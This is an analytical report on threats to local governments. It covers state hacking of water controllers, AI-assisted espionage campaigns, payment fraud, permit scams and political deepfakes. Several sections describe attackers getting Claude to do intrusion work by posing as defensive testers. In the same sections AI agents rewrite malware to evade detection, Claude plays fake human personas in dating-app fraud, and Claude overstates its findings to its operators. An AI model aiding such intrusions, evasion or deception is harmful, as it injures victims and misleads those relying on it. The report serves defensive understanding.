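The attacker in Monterrey gave up on the water utility's gateway and went back to stealing identities. Hackers working for a government may target the equipment itself. By early 2024, such groups had reached several small American utilities, though investigators haven't reported that AI helped any of the groups.

### Littleton, Aliquippa and Muleshoe

According to Towns (2026), in *Governing Luminaries*, the FBI and CISA told the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, in 2023 that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into its network. Dragos later estimated that the group had been there for more than 300 days. The hackers took information about the local grid's layout and how staff operated it, but no sensitive customer data. The utility's general manager told The Register that they had got in through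 a firewall that an outside contractor hadn't updated.

Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times reporter, thinks China wants to be able to cut off towns' water and fuel during a conflict over Taiwan, partly to slow the movement of American forces and partly to make the public question whether Taiwan is worth the trouble. Perlroth now invests in security start-ups, which benefit from fear of such attacks, but US agencies reached a similar conclusion about Volt Typhoon in February 2024. The theft at Littleton also fits this explanation, because a criminal would struggle to sell a plan of a small town's grid, but the plan would help someone who might later want to switch off the power.

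In November 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers attacked the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They took over a controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps, at a station that regulated water pressure, and made its screen display a message saying that Israeli-made equipment was a target. The group probably chose Aliquippa only because the controller was made by an Israeli company, Unitronics. Staff ran the station by hand and the water kept flowing. CISA thought the attackers had exploited a poor password and a controller that anyone could reach from the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and reports that its campaign compromised at least 75 devices.

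In January 2024 a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took manual control. A group calling itself Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of someone changing settings on the controls of Texas water systems. Muleshoe's city manager told CNN that the hackers had used the remote login for the software that ran the tank. Nearby Hale Center counted 37,000 attempts in four days to log in to its firewall and unplugged the system. US prosecutors later alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded, funded and directed the group. The US Treasury, which sanctioned two of its members in 2024, said the group had avoided causing major damage only because it lacked technical skill.

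None of these break-ins required an undisclosed vulnerability. The groups differed much more in what they did afterwards. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for most of a year, while the other two revealed themselves within hours or days to frighten people.

### Water controllers in 2026

The FBI advisory describes more capable attacks by an Iranian-affiliated group, which has disrupted controllers at US organisations, including local governments, water systems and energy companies, since at least March 2026. The FBI thinks the attacks escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. The group looked for poorly configured controllers on the internet, then connected to them from rented servers using the manufacturers' programming software.

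It first copied the project file, which contains the controller's program and settings and so shows much of how the site works. Then it changed the file and sent it back. At one victim, the attackers kept the parts of the program that the plant needed to run and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. They also altered the readings on operators' screens and disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone knowing. Making these changes is much harder than displaying a slogan. In a few cases the campaign interrupted operations and cost the victims money. The FBI reports no use of AI.

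ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, which identifies the attackers as CyberAv3ngers. The FBI says only that the new campaign resembles the earlier one, but both accounts include the same rented server in Switzerland, so they probably describe the same operation. Unit 42 says the group spent 18 months preparing. Every month from March to June 2026, it equipped the Swiss server to communicate with another type of industrial system. Because the servers ran genuine engineering software, their traffic resembled an engineer's ordinary work.

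A larger set of attacks followed in July. Late that month, hackers disrupted technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). CISA eventually counted over 100 water systems targeted that month, often through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Many owners didn't know their controllers were online, as CPO Magazine's *CISA: A Coordinated Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Affected Over 100 Water Systems* reports.

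Dragos has since found an even wider campaign, according to NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026). In two waves, hackers reached thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries, locking some operators out and quietly altering machinery settings. They used new malware that communicated directly with the devices. AI may have helped write it, as it does much new software, but the attackers could reach so many sites because operators had left their controllers exposed.

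The case against Iran is weaker for the July hacks than for the earlier campaign. A memo sent to water utilities at the time mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence (DiMolfetta, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026). By September, the US government had made only a tentative attribution (News From The States, *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for New Hampshire’s water suppliers*, 2026).

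Even a successful attack could do residents little harm. Alpena Township, Michigan, lost remote monitoring of its water and sewers in an attack on 27 July but kept both services running, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). It isn't clear how the attackers got in, or whether the attack was part of the same campaign.

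Chinese hackers have also continued to target energy networks. In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had spent years using hacked internet-connected devices to attack power companies and federal agencies, including the Department of Energy, according to Jones (2026) in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

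### The campaign of November 2025

The best-known report of a state using AI to hack came from Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude scouted the targets, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted what it found. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

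Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its findings.

Security researchers criticised the report for omitting technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could look for or outsiders could verify. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the hackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

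Tentler's doubt is hard to maintain now that outside researchers have read the attacker's own records of the Mexican campaign, which show Claude running thousands of commands. Beaumont's point still holds for most of what Anthropic has published since, although the company's September 2026 report includes technical indicators for several cases. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure of 80% to 90%.

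### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007

Anthropic links the group GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents revised each program until it was no longer detected. Other agents registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. People chose the targets but otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

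The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and arms companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system worked. To reach particular travellers, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so both Microsoft and Anthropic have seen that part of the operation.

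One of the group's methods would work just as well on a county. The group tricked people into approving access to their Microsoft email through the genuine sign-in process, which can get around a second login check because the victim completes it. Rebuilding malware would also help attackers against a town that relies on ordinary antivirus software. Staff who watch for unusual behaviour would have a better chance than the software of noticing the intruder.

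GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and says that some of what it collected matched the interests of state intelligence. This does not establish that the operators worked for the state. Two of them were undergraduates. CyberScoop says the pair ran the whole exploit research programme, but Anthropic describes a larger team. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

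Their most important project was a search for new vulnerabilities. AI agents took apart the software inside firewalls and similar network devices, suggested where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the product. The agents kept working while the operators were away, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible zero-days. A suspected flaw may not work outside a laboratory, but the team did produce working exploits for several families of network and security devices, and then tried them against government organisations in several countries.

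This research could plausibly lead to an attack on a small utility. Volt Typhoon entered Littleton through a firewall, and many towns use the same few brands of firewall as government ministries. The hackers were able to use an old flaw at Littleton because nobody had installed the update. A steady supply of new flaws would also expose towns that install updates promptly.

### What Google and Microsoft have found

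Google's February 2026 report on attackers' use of AI describes groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Gemini to research targets, write lures and fix code. A Chinese group, APT31, told Gemini to act as a security expert and plan tests of weaknesses at specific US targets that Google didn't name. Iran's APT42 used it to find email addresses and invent believable reasons for contacting people. Google had not seen state groups make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. The most striking case Google has reported since then, the zero-day that AI probably helped to find, involved criminals.

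Much of Microsoft's March 2026 account of how attackers use AI covers North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities. They use AI to invent work histories, alter photographs and keep up with the work once hired. A county that hires remote contractors could be deceived as easily as a company, though most known employers have been companies.

Neither company reported a state using AI to shut down a local service. Most of the help they describe is with research and writing, which state groups could already do but which AI would speed up.

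### Where AI use and local targets meet

Anthropic doesn't identify a city, county or town among the victims of GTG-20006, GTG-10007 or the November 2025 campaign. Vague descriptions such as "multiple government agencies" could include local bodies, but the victims Anthropic describes in detail are national agencies and companies. GTG-10007 took pupils' data from an education technology company, the same route the thieves who breached PowerSchool used to reach American schools. But Anthropic says the group carried out its hands-on intrusions only against victims in China.

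The closest overlap appears in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued in August with the FBI, CISA and two other agencies. The warning says attackers were using AI to write programs that exploit Siemens industrial controllers in the United States and were disguising these programs as ordinary monitoring tools. Water was among the sectors they targeted most. The programs could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies think the attackers were mainly learning about the sites and testing their tools, in preparation for causing disruption later.

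In this case AI built the tools. The warning doesn't identify the attacker or country, or specify whether any of the water systems belonged to a local government, though many American water systems do. The Iranian-affiliated group in the FBI advisory also attacked Siemens controllers that summer, so it is an obvious suspect. However, the FBI describes the group using the manufacturers' own software, while the NSA describes home-made programs built from publicly available code, but one group could easily use both.

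There is no publicly documented case of a named state group using AI to disrupt a local government. The most obvious explanation is that the secrets worth stealing are held by ministries, armed forces and arms companies. Another is that victims can rarely tell that an attacker used AI. If Volt Typhoon had asked a model to interpret the grid data it stole at Littleton, nothing on the utility's computers would have shown it. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that states aren't using AI to attack utilities, though it is fairly good evidence that AI hasn't been essential to those attacks.

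### Has AI closed the skill gap?

Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state hackers from everyone else, and that they now differ mainly in their intentions. It notes that GTG-20006, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and a lone political hacker all used AI agents to attack many victims at once, and says that each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

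State officials have made similar claims. Darby (2026, *State and Local Cybersecurity*), Tennessee's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that attackers can now move between systems in minutes or seconds. At the same hearing, Colin Ahern, New York State's director of security and intelligence, was inconsistent about whether the gap between states and criminals had already closed. He said at one point that it had been allowed to vanish and at another that it was "bound to collapse". He expected the effort and skill needed for sophisticated attacks to fall sharply within six months. Both officials were asking Congress for money.

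Anthropic's claim is largely right about breaking in and stealing data. Students found possible new flaws in security products, which used to be specialists' work, and Google's zero-day case also supports the claim. But the people in these cases weren't beginners. One student had professional experience, and the political hacker wrote a custom scanning program. AI seems to have let capable individuals do a team's work, which fits what Talos found in attackers' records. How large a team they would have needed before AI is uncertain, given that the SamSam indictment named only two men.

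Amateurs could already break into a small water system almost as easily as state-linked hackers could. The hackers in Aliquippa and Muleshoe needed only an exposed device and a weak or stolen login. AI can find more of these devices faster, but anyone can already look them up on public scanning services without AI.

Causing serious damage requires patience, among other things. Volt Typhoon spent most of a year in Littleton without earning anything, and CyberAv3ngers prepared for 18 months. AI makes waiting easier. GTG-10007's agents saved their target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so they could resume where they had left off. But someone still has to pay for the servers and want a result that may never be needed. A ransomware affiliate who stayed in a town's network for 300 days would risk discovery for no extra money. This part of the difference comes from intent and funding,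 as Anthropic says, so a better model won't remove it.

Intelligence is harder to replace. A state that wants to slow an army's movements has to know which port or base depends on which utility, and when an outage would do the most damage. Some of this is public, and GTG-10007 used 13 AI agents to collect public material, including US military documents, on a schedule. Other parts come from spies, intercepted messages or years of earlier break-ins, which a criminal with the same model doesn't have.

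Attackers also need to know the plant. According to the NSA warning, AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write attack tools for industrial equipment. But someone with a tool that can change a number in a controller's memory still has to know which number keeps a tank from overflowing, and what the operator will do when the reading looks wrong. In the case the FBI describes, the attackers stole the project file and so understood the program well enough to remove its protection while leaving the plant running. Language models are good at reading unfamiliar programs, and Mythos Preview's success on AISI's Cooling Tower range suggests that this barrier is falling too. However, the range is a simulation, without a real plant's worn valves, undocumented repairs, or operators who know the sound of a pump running dry.

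Ahern also argued that a government that poisons a town's water risks retaliation, while a small group may not care. That argument doesn't depend on the gap having fully closed. Among the cases so far, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn comes closest to this danger. It had the intent and could reach the controls, and by the Treasury's account its lack of skill had kept the damage small. An AI adviser that could explain a stolen project file would help such a group far more than it would help Volt Typhoon. But it couldn't turn the physical switch that some controllers have to block remote changes to their program. The FBI recommends leaving that switch in the "run" position after checking that nobody has tampered with the program.

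## Fraud against public money

Thieves who divert a payment mostly read documents and write letters, and don't have to understand how a pump works or take over a server. Language models read and write well. But thieves were already stealing millions from local governments with letters they wrote themselves, so it isn't obvious how much more they would steal with better ones.

### From council minutes to a phone call

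The fraud starts with research in public records. Council minutes show which company won a contract, for how much, and often which official manages it. Published payment lists show how regularly the council pays the company. Before AI, thieves had to read these documents themselves, because each council lays them out differently and ordinary programs struggle to extract the details. A language model can search the minutes of hundreds of councils for the contractor, amount and official for each contract.

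Next, the thief has to sound like the supplier. A model can imitate the supplier's style from its published letters, and can do so much better from emails in a hacked mailbox. Style may not matter much, though, because most accounts departments write in much the same way, and a correct contract number is probably more convincing than familiar wording.

The clerk may then ask for a form or an explanation, and a slow or clumsy answer can expose the thief. A model can reply immediately and keep track of months of correspondence. It can also carry on many such conversations at once, which a small gang would find difficult.

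The fraud may also involve a phone call. Voice-cloning software needs a recording of the speaker, and many councils post videos of meetings in which officials and contractors talk at length. A thief could use a cloned voice to call the clerk, or to answer when the clerk calls the number in the thief's email. The clerk can avoid this by calling the number already on file, so thieves may try to change that number first. An office should therefore check a new phone number as carefully as a new bank account.

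Prosecutors accuse three people of using deepfakes and voice cloning to pose as executives and attorneys and steal money, Miller (2026) reports in *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*. The alleged victims were companies, according to Katersky (2026), in *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*. A county treasurer who takes instructions by phone could fall for the same trick.

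### Mobile and Underwood

The city of Mobile, Alabama, lost $14.7 million in October 2026 to thieves who had been talking to its staff since May. *Mobile's finance chief says scammers worked City Hall for months* (Everett, 2026) gives the finance director's account. The thieves posed as a supplier, copied in the names of real people, and exchanged emails, documents and phone calls with city employees over a couple of months. An employee sent them a genuine invoice from the company building the city's $300 million arena. The city then changed the company's bank details without properly verifying the change, and on 2 October it paid the company's monthly instalment to the thieves.

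The request had gone through several people, but the genuine invoice and the long correspondence made it look legitimate to those higher up. Extra approvers add little protection if they all rely on the same emails.

The first questions came on 7 October. A hurricane and a bank holiday then distracted everyone, and the finance director didn't learn that the money was gone until 16 October. Mobile had recovered an earlier stolen payment because it acted within 72 hours, but this time 72 hours had already passed before the first questions came. The arena's $15 million contingency fund is covering the builder's bill, and the FBI and Secret Service are investigating.

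Underwood, a small city in Minnesota, lost a smaller sum, but it was more than the city's entire budget. MPR News' *City of Underwood lost nearly $437,000 in email scam, according to charges* (2026) reports that a clerk received an email on 30 March that seemed to come from an engineering company that had worked on a water treatment plant for the city. The clerk made two transfers, and the real company later asked for its money. She said she had learned around 1 April that someone had hacked her email. If the thieves had been reading it, they could have found out about the unpaid bill without AI.

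Detectives froze the account that received the money, and a man in South Carolina called to ask why. According to the complaint, he admitted receiving the money, wiring some of it to an online friend called "Peter" and keeping $5,000 for his help. He says $421,000 went back to the city. He faces two felony theft charges. If the complaint is right, he was one of the money mules Herley described, and he kept about 1% of the stolen money.

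Other places have lost similar amounts. Liberty, Texas, sent about $600,000 to an impostor (Barbee, 2026, *City of Liberty sends nearly $600K to fraudulent account*). Yavapai County, Arizona, lost $868,982 to someone imitating a business partner but recovered all except $18,787 (Giddens, 2026, *Yavapai County confident in systems after email scam*). Nobody faced charges in the Arizona case.

The accounts of the Mobile and Underwood thefts don't mention AI, and neither theft required it. In Mobile, any confident voice would have been enough to fool staff on the phone unless they knew the person being impersonated. AI wouldn't have saved the thieves much money either. If one of them had worked on Mobile full time for five months at $5,000 a month, the labour would have cost $25,000, less than 0.2% of what they stole. AI would make more difference to a gang that wanted to put that much work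 into each of fifty small towns.

### How Portland's money was caught

<br>

The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025) describes a fraud against the city of Portland, Oregon. In February 2025, someone posing as a contractor's employee got into a payment system and replaced the contractor's bank details. The city's next payment to the contractor went to the impostor's account, but a check on the payment then kept the thieves from getting the money.

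The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly review from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), gives the rest of the story. The FBI had the account frozen after someone buying property in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it in March and reported the fraud. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked Portland's bank to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent. On 16 April the FBI seized $6,748,680 that was still in the account.

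Portland was lucky that an earlier victim had reported the same account. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze the money in 3,900 frauds of all kinds and froze 58% of it. A town would do better to call the supplier before paying. We rarely hear about the thefts that such calls prevent, because a clerk who uncovers a false request has no loss to report, so published cases make payment checks look less effective than they are.

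The Portland case also shows that offices need to check every change of bank details, however it is made. A rule that covered only email requests would have missed an impostor who changed the record directly. The employee who calls the supplier to confirm a change should take the number from the original contract, and the person who approves the payment should ask that employee whom they spoke to instead of rereading the emails.

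Mobile's mayor has proposed using paper cheques for payments of $1 million or more. That would have prevented the arena theft if the city had handed the cheque to someone it knew at the building company. But the losses in Underwood, Liberty and Yavapai County were all below that threshold, and losses of that size would harm a smaller government more than they would harm Mobile.

### False bills in a city's name

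Criminals also pose as local governments to steal from people who deal with those governments. The FBI's *Criminals Impersonating City and County Officials in Phishing Emails* (March 2026) warned of false fees for planning and zoning permits. The criminals use public records to find people with active applications, then email them posing as planning officials. The emails threaten delays or penalties and ask for payment by bank transfer, payment app or cryptocurrency, according to Permit Sonoma's *Permit Fees Scam* (2026), a notice from a California county's permit office.

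These emails can be convincing because much of their content is true. Palm Beach County warns in *Phishing Scam Impersonating Planning, Zoning and Building Department* that they may include the correct address, the case number and the name of a real official. In Cleveland, criminals posed as the city's planning director and other senior staff to demand thousands of dollars, according to *Cleveland warns of scammers posing as city employees, demanding thousands* (Morgan, 2026).

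Governments and their suppliers can be targets too. *When Fake Invoices Reach Local Offices* (2026) reports that Wayne County, New York, warned its towns and villages about false bills for planning reviews, some of which mentioned real proposals. Fairfax County, Virginia, has told its suppliers that it won't ask them for payment by email.

Criminals don't necessarily need AI to put permit details into fraudulent letters. Many permit databases are neatly organised, so a simple program can copy each address and case number into a standard letter. AI helps more when the details are in the minutes of a planning meeting.

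Saving labour could matter a great deal here because each theft is small. If one applicant in 1,000 pays a false fee of $3,000, each email brings in $3 on average. In the 2024 phishing trial, researching and writing a personal email took 34 minutes by hand but cost about four cents with AI. For $3, the work would hardly be worth doing by hand in a rich country, but it would be very profitable with AI.

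The City of Minneapolis' *Phishing campaign about permits hits Minneapolis* (2026) reports at least 15 of these phishing emails in a year and no known victims. A city of that size probably has far more than 15 active permit applications, so either the criminals wrote to only a few applicants or most recipients didn't report the emails.

False demands for unpaid tolls and parking fines usually take less research, because criminals can text the same message to huge numbers of people, some of whom will have used a toll road recently. Sending these messages already took little labour, so AI can improve the wording but can't save much work.

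A simple public rule helps against all these scams. Permit Sonoma tells applicants that it never accepts fees by bank transfer, payment app or cryptocurrency. An applicant who knows this can reject a false bill without judging whether it looks genuine.

### What the FBI counted

FBI figures show that payment diversion fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise, grew slowly between 2023 and 2025, while government impersonation roughly doubled.

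| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise: complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | 135 |
| Business email compromise: losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million |
| Government impersonation: complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | 260 |
| Government impersonation: losses | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million | $7.1 million |

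Losses to business email compromise were only about 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, although language models had improved greatly. The FBI's total for losses to all internet crime grew from about $4 billion in 2020 to $20.8 billion in 2025, and Mobile's mayor mistakenly cited those figures as losses to business email compromise alone.

GovExec (2026) links the rise in government impersonation to a wider surge in fraud that uses AI voice and messaging tools. AI may have contributed, but fewer than 1% of the complaints mention it. The FBI also treats government impersonation as a form of call-centre fraud and describes raids on call centres in India that employed people to make the calls.

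None of these figures is specific to local government. The business email compromise figures include companies and home buyers, and the impersonation figures include cases of criminals posing as national officials. The figures also leave out victims who never complained to the FBI.

### How would a victim know?

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. In 2025 it counted 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. Its breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of them, so its count of 135 business email compromise complaints may be too low. The FBI didn't collect this information in earlier years, so the data can't show a trend.

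The count depends on what victims noticed or guessed. Someone who lost money on a fake AI trading program might mention AI even if the criminals hadn't used it. A clerk fooled by an AI-written email would probably not mention it, because a well-written email looks the same whoever wrote it. The FBI argues that AI's small share of investment losses shows many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the share would also be small if most of the criminals didn't use AI.

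Victims have a better chance of recognising a deepfake, since the lips may not match the words, or the real person may later say that they never made the call. Even then, a voice call could have come from a human mimic. The best evidence comes from the criminals' computers and AI companies' records, but investigators may never get either. In the Underwood case, they seized a phone belonging to the man who received the money, but his messages were about where to send it, and he may not have known how the thieves wrote their emails.

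The $129 million case suggests that a lot of fraud is missing from the complaints. The alleged scheme involved more than four times the losses reported in all 2025 business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI. The comparison is rough, because the scheme was global and prosecutors' figures may cover a different period.

### Scripts, translators and forced labour

Fraud rings have a stronger reason to use AI than the thieves in Mobile did, because they have to keep up thousands of conversations. The FBI says organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of the big cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The workers' scripts can't cover every question a victim might ask, and workers who don't speak the victim's language need a translator. A language model can translate, answer questions and vary its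 wording for each victim.

According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio it tracks as GTG-15001 built more than 20 dating apps, told users that everyone on them was human, and charged them to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 characters played by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Sending that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours every day.

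The studio still needed people. For every three AI characters, it paid one real person to make video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured users that the app was genuine. Another AI model suggested replies for these workers, so they often only had to tap one, and a third made profile pictures.

AI could replace much of the typing that fraud rings now force people to do, but it won't necessarily free those people. A ring might instead make them handle video calls or more victims. Rings that don't pay their workers also save less by replacing them than a studio that pays its workers for each message. Better live deepfakes would reduce the need for people on video calls as well.

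Thieves who divert payments also need accounts to receive the money, and AI might help them find people who can provide those accounts. The man charged in the Underwood case said he was helping an online friend, and the owner of the account that received Portland's money was the victim of another scam. Software that can keep up conversations with 25,000 people could also help recruit money mules, though Anthropic doesn't report that the dating-app studio did this.

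## Political hacking and blackmail of officials

Political hackers, unlike thieves who divert a payment, usually want people to notice the theft, because a stolen membership list hurts a party only once others can read it.

### One hacker, 42 targets

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic, which tracks the hacker as GTG-50029, believes one person ran the campaign. The hacker kept a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them.

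The campaign ran for a month on stolen AI access keys, and its traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. The hacker wrote a program to find keys that developers had left in public software packages. AI agents then scouted the targets' systems, reviewed their code and checked findings from other models.

The hacker's signature technique exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, to create an administrator account without a valid login. Claude helped write and debug the exploit, which worked on at least four victims' sites. In a simpler break-in, the hacker's agents repeatedly queried a search function that a platform for managing political campaigns had left exposed, and copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

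The hacker also took lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications that included data about minors. At one media outlet, hidden code on the website profiled thousands of readers' browsers while the hacker looked for the editors' logins. The hacker tampered with another victim's backups, so restoring the site would also have restored the hacker's access.

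Finally, the hacker built a search site called "fafsearch", which combined the newly stolen files with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health numbers and information from justice systems. Visitors to the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site, could search by name for people connected with one political movement. Anthropic doesn't name the movement, and it measures the campaign by what the hacker took, which doesn't show how many people used the site or what happened to the people listed on it.

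### What one person could do without AI

Even before language models, a lone hacker could expose politicians on a large scale. In December 2018, a 20-year-old German student published private data about roughly 1,000 politicians, journalists and celebrities. He later told police he had acted alone.

Without AI, one capable programmer could still have done much of what GTG-50029 did. Existing tools can find exposed keys, and a short script could have copied the 140,000 records. The search site would have taken longer, since it had to match names, phone numbers and identity numbers across files with little in common. Finding a new flaw in WordPress takes more skill. A gifted hacker might have managed any one of these tasks, but probably not all of them against 42 targets in a few months, so AI seems to have increased the range of tasks and number of targets more than it added any single ability.

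Anthropic names no council among the targets, but a similar campaign could easily reach local politicians. Many councillors belong to national parties, and a local branch may keep its members' details on the same campaign platform as the national leadership. The branch would then depend on the platform's security, much as towns depend on the security of their software suppliers. If volunteers run the branch's own website, they may well restore it from a backup without checking the backup for tampering.

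Councillors' names and politics are already public, so a site like fafsearch would mainly expose other details, such as their phone numbers. Donors and ordinary members could lose more, because any parent or colleague might be able to look up the party membership of a teacher or council employee who had joined privately.

### Invented newspapers

Spreading false news takes less technical skill than hacking. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted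 the articles.

The agency could use AI to fill 70 newspapers, but few real people seem to have taken any notice. Anthropic found little observable engagement with most of the articles and put the campaign at the second-lowest of six levels on a scale of how far such material spreads. Some people may have read the articles without reacting, and Anthropic banned the agency before it had built a genuine audience.

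Iranian operatives instead tried to reach readers through existing news outlets. They used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 made-up stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies such campaigns, said the stories were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. A single false story in a town's only newspaper could do more harm than 70 websites nobody visits.

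AI also makes it easier to tailor propaganda to small areas. Anthropic linked another operation to an Istanbul technology company, which used census and voting data to target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The company managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that its material had spread into genuine communities. The same method could work for council wards if someone were willing to pay for it.

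### Fake videos of mayors and councillors

Online community groups, where residents already gather, can make it easier for a fake video of a local politician to find an audience. One video appeared to show Pete Kilbane, the deputy leader of City of York Council in northern England, handing cash to men in balaclavas. Police advised him to increase security at his home, according to Winson in *City of York councillor targeted by AI deepfakes*. Someone also shared an image that falsely quoted him on religious festivals. The council worried that a steady stream of fakes would make residents doubt genuine information about its services.

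In June 2025 an AI video of councillor Campbell Rollo firing a military-style gun appeared on a community Facebook page in Nelson, New Zealand, with a caption saying this was who residents were voting for. The video had an AI video site's watermark and later disappeared from the page, Scoop reports. In July 2026 the mayor of Pazardzhik, Bulgaria, went to the police and prosecutors after an anonymous account posted a deepfake of him taking a bribe, according to the OECD's *Bulgarian Mayor Victim of AI-Generated Deepfake Corruption Video* (2026).

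Some fakes come from local rivals. In January 2026 Alastair Chambers, a councillor in Gloucester, England, posted an AI video of the city's mayor refusing to let councillors investigate a "missing £8m", and then laughing. The mayor said the video and other online material had led "a fair number of people" to believe, wrongly, that he had refused a public debate. Chambers said he had recreated a refusal the mayor had sent by email, and that the mayor approved a meeting within hours of the video's appearance (Eichler, 2026, *Mayor hits back after fake AI video*). The mayor, who was complaining about the video, and Chambers, who was proud of it, both had reason to say it had worked, and neither offered a measurement of its effect.

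Elsewhere in England, two councillors in Wealden were reported to the police over a sexist AI video of political opponents, according to PoliticsJOE. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a county Republican committee in Virginia released three AI-generated advertisements attacking the state's governor. Before South Korea's local elections in June 2026, a candidate became the first person reported to police there under new laws on election deepfakes, according to the OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026). Local rivals get less attention than hackers and foreign governments, but they know which accusations residents will find believable.

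These cases show that fakes can frighten officials and waste their time, but not how many residents believed the fakes or changed their votes because of them. A third of respondents to a 2025 survey of English and Welsh councils saw deepfake disinformation as a great risk, according to the LGA, but this figure doesn't show how many fakes there were.

Fakes aimed at elections don't need AI either. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. US officials blamed Russia. Fortune (2024) reports that local election officials and police debunked the video within three hours of the public reporting it, and experts told PolitiFact that it showed no signs of AI generation. By June 2026 several social media accounts were sharing an AI image of someone stuffing ballot boxes in California, which PolitiFact (2026) rated false.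 AI removes the need to print and film fake ballots, but an official who knows what real ballots look like can still expose the fake quickly.

Officials shouldn't rely on chatbots to detect AI-generated media. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center, a law institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even files they had generated themselves.

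### Blackmailing a person

An office extorted through ransomware or data theft can call in lawyers, restore its systems from backups and decide as an institution whether to pay. A blackmailed official faces the threat alone and may be too ashamed to tell anyone. A ban on ransom payments by public bodies probably wouldn't stop a councillor from paying out of personal savings.

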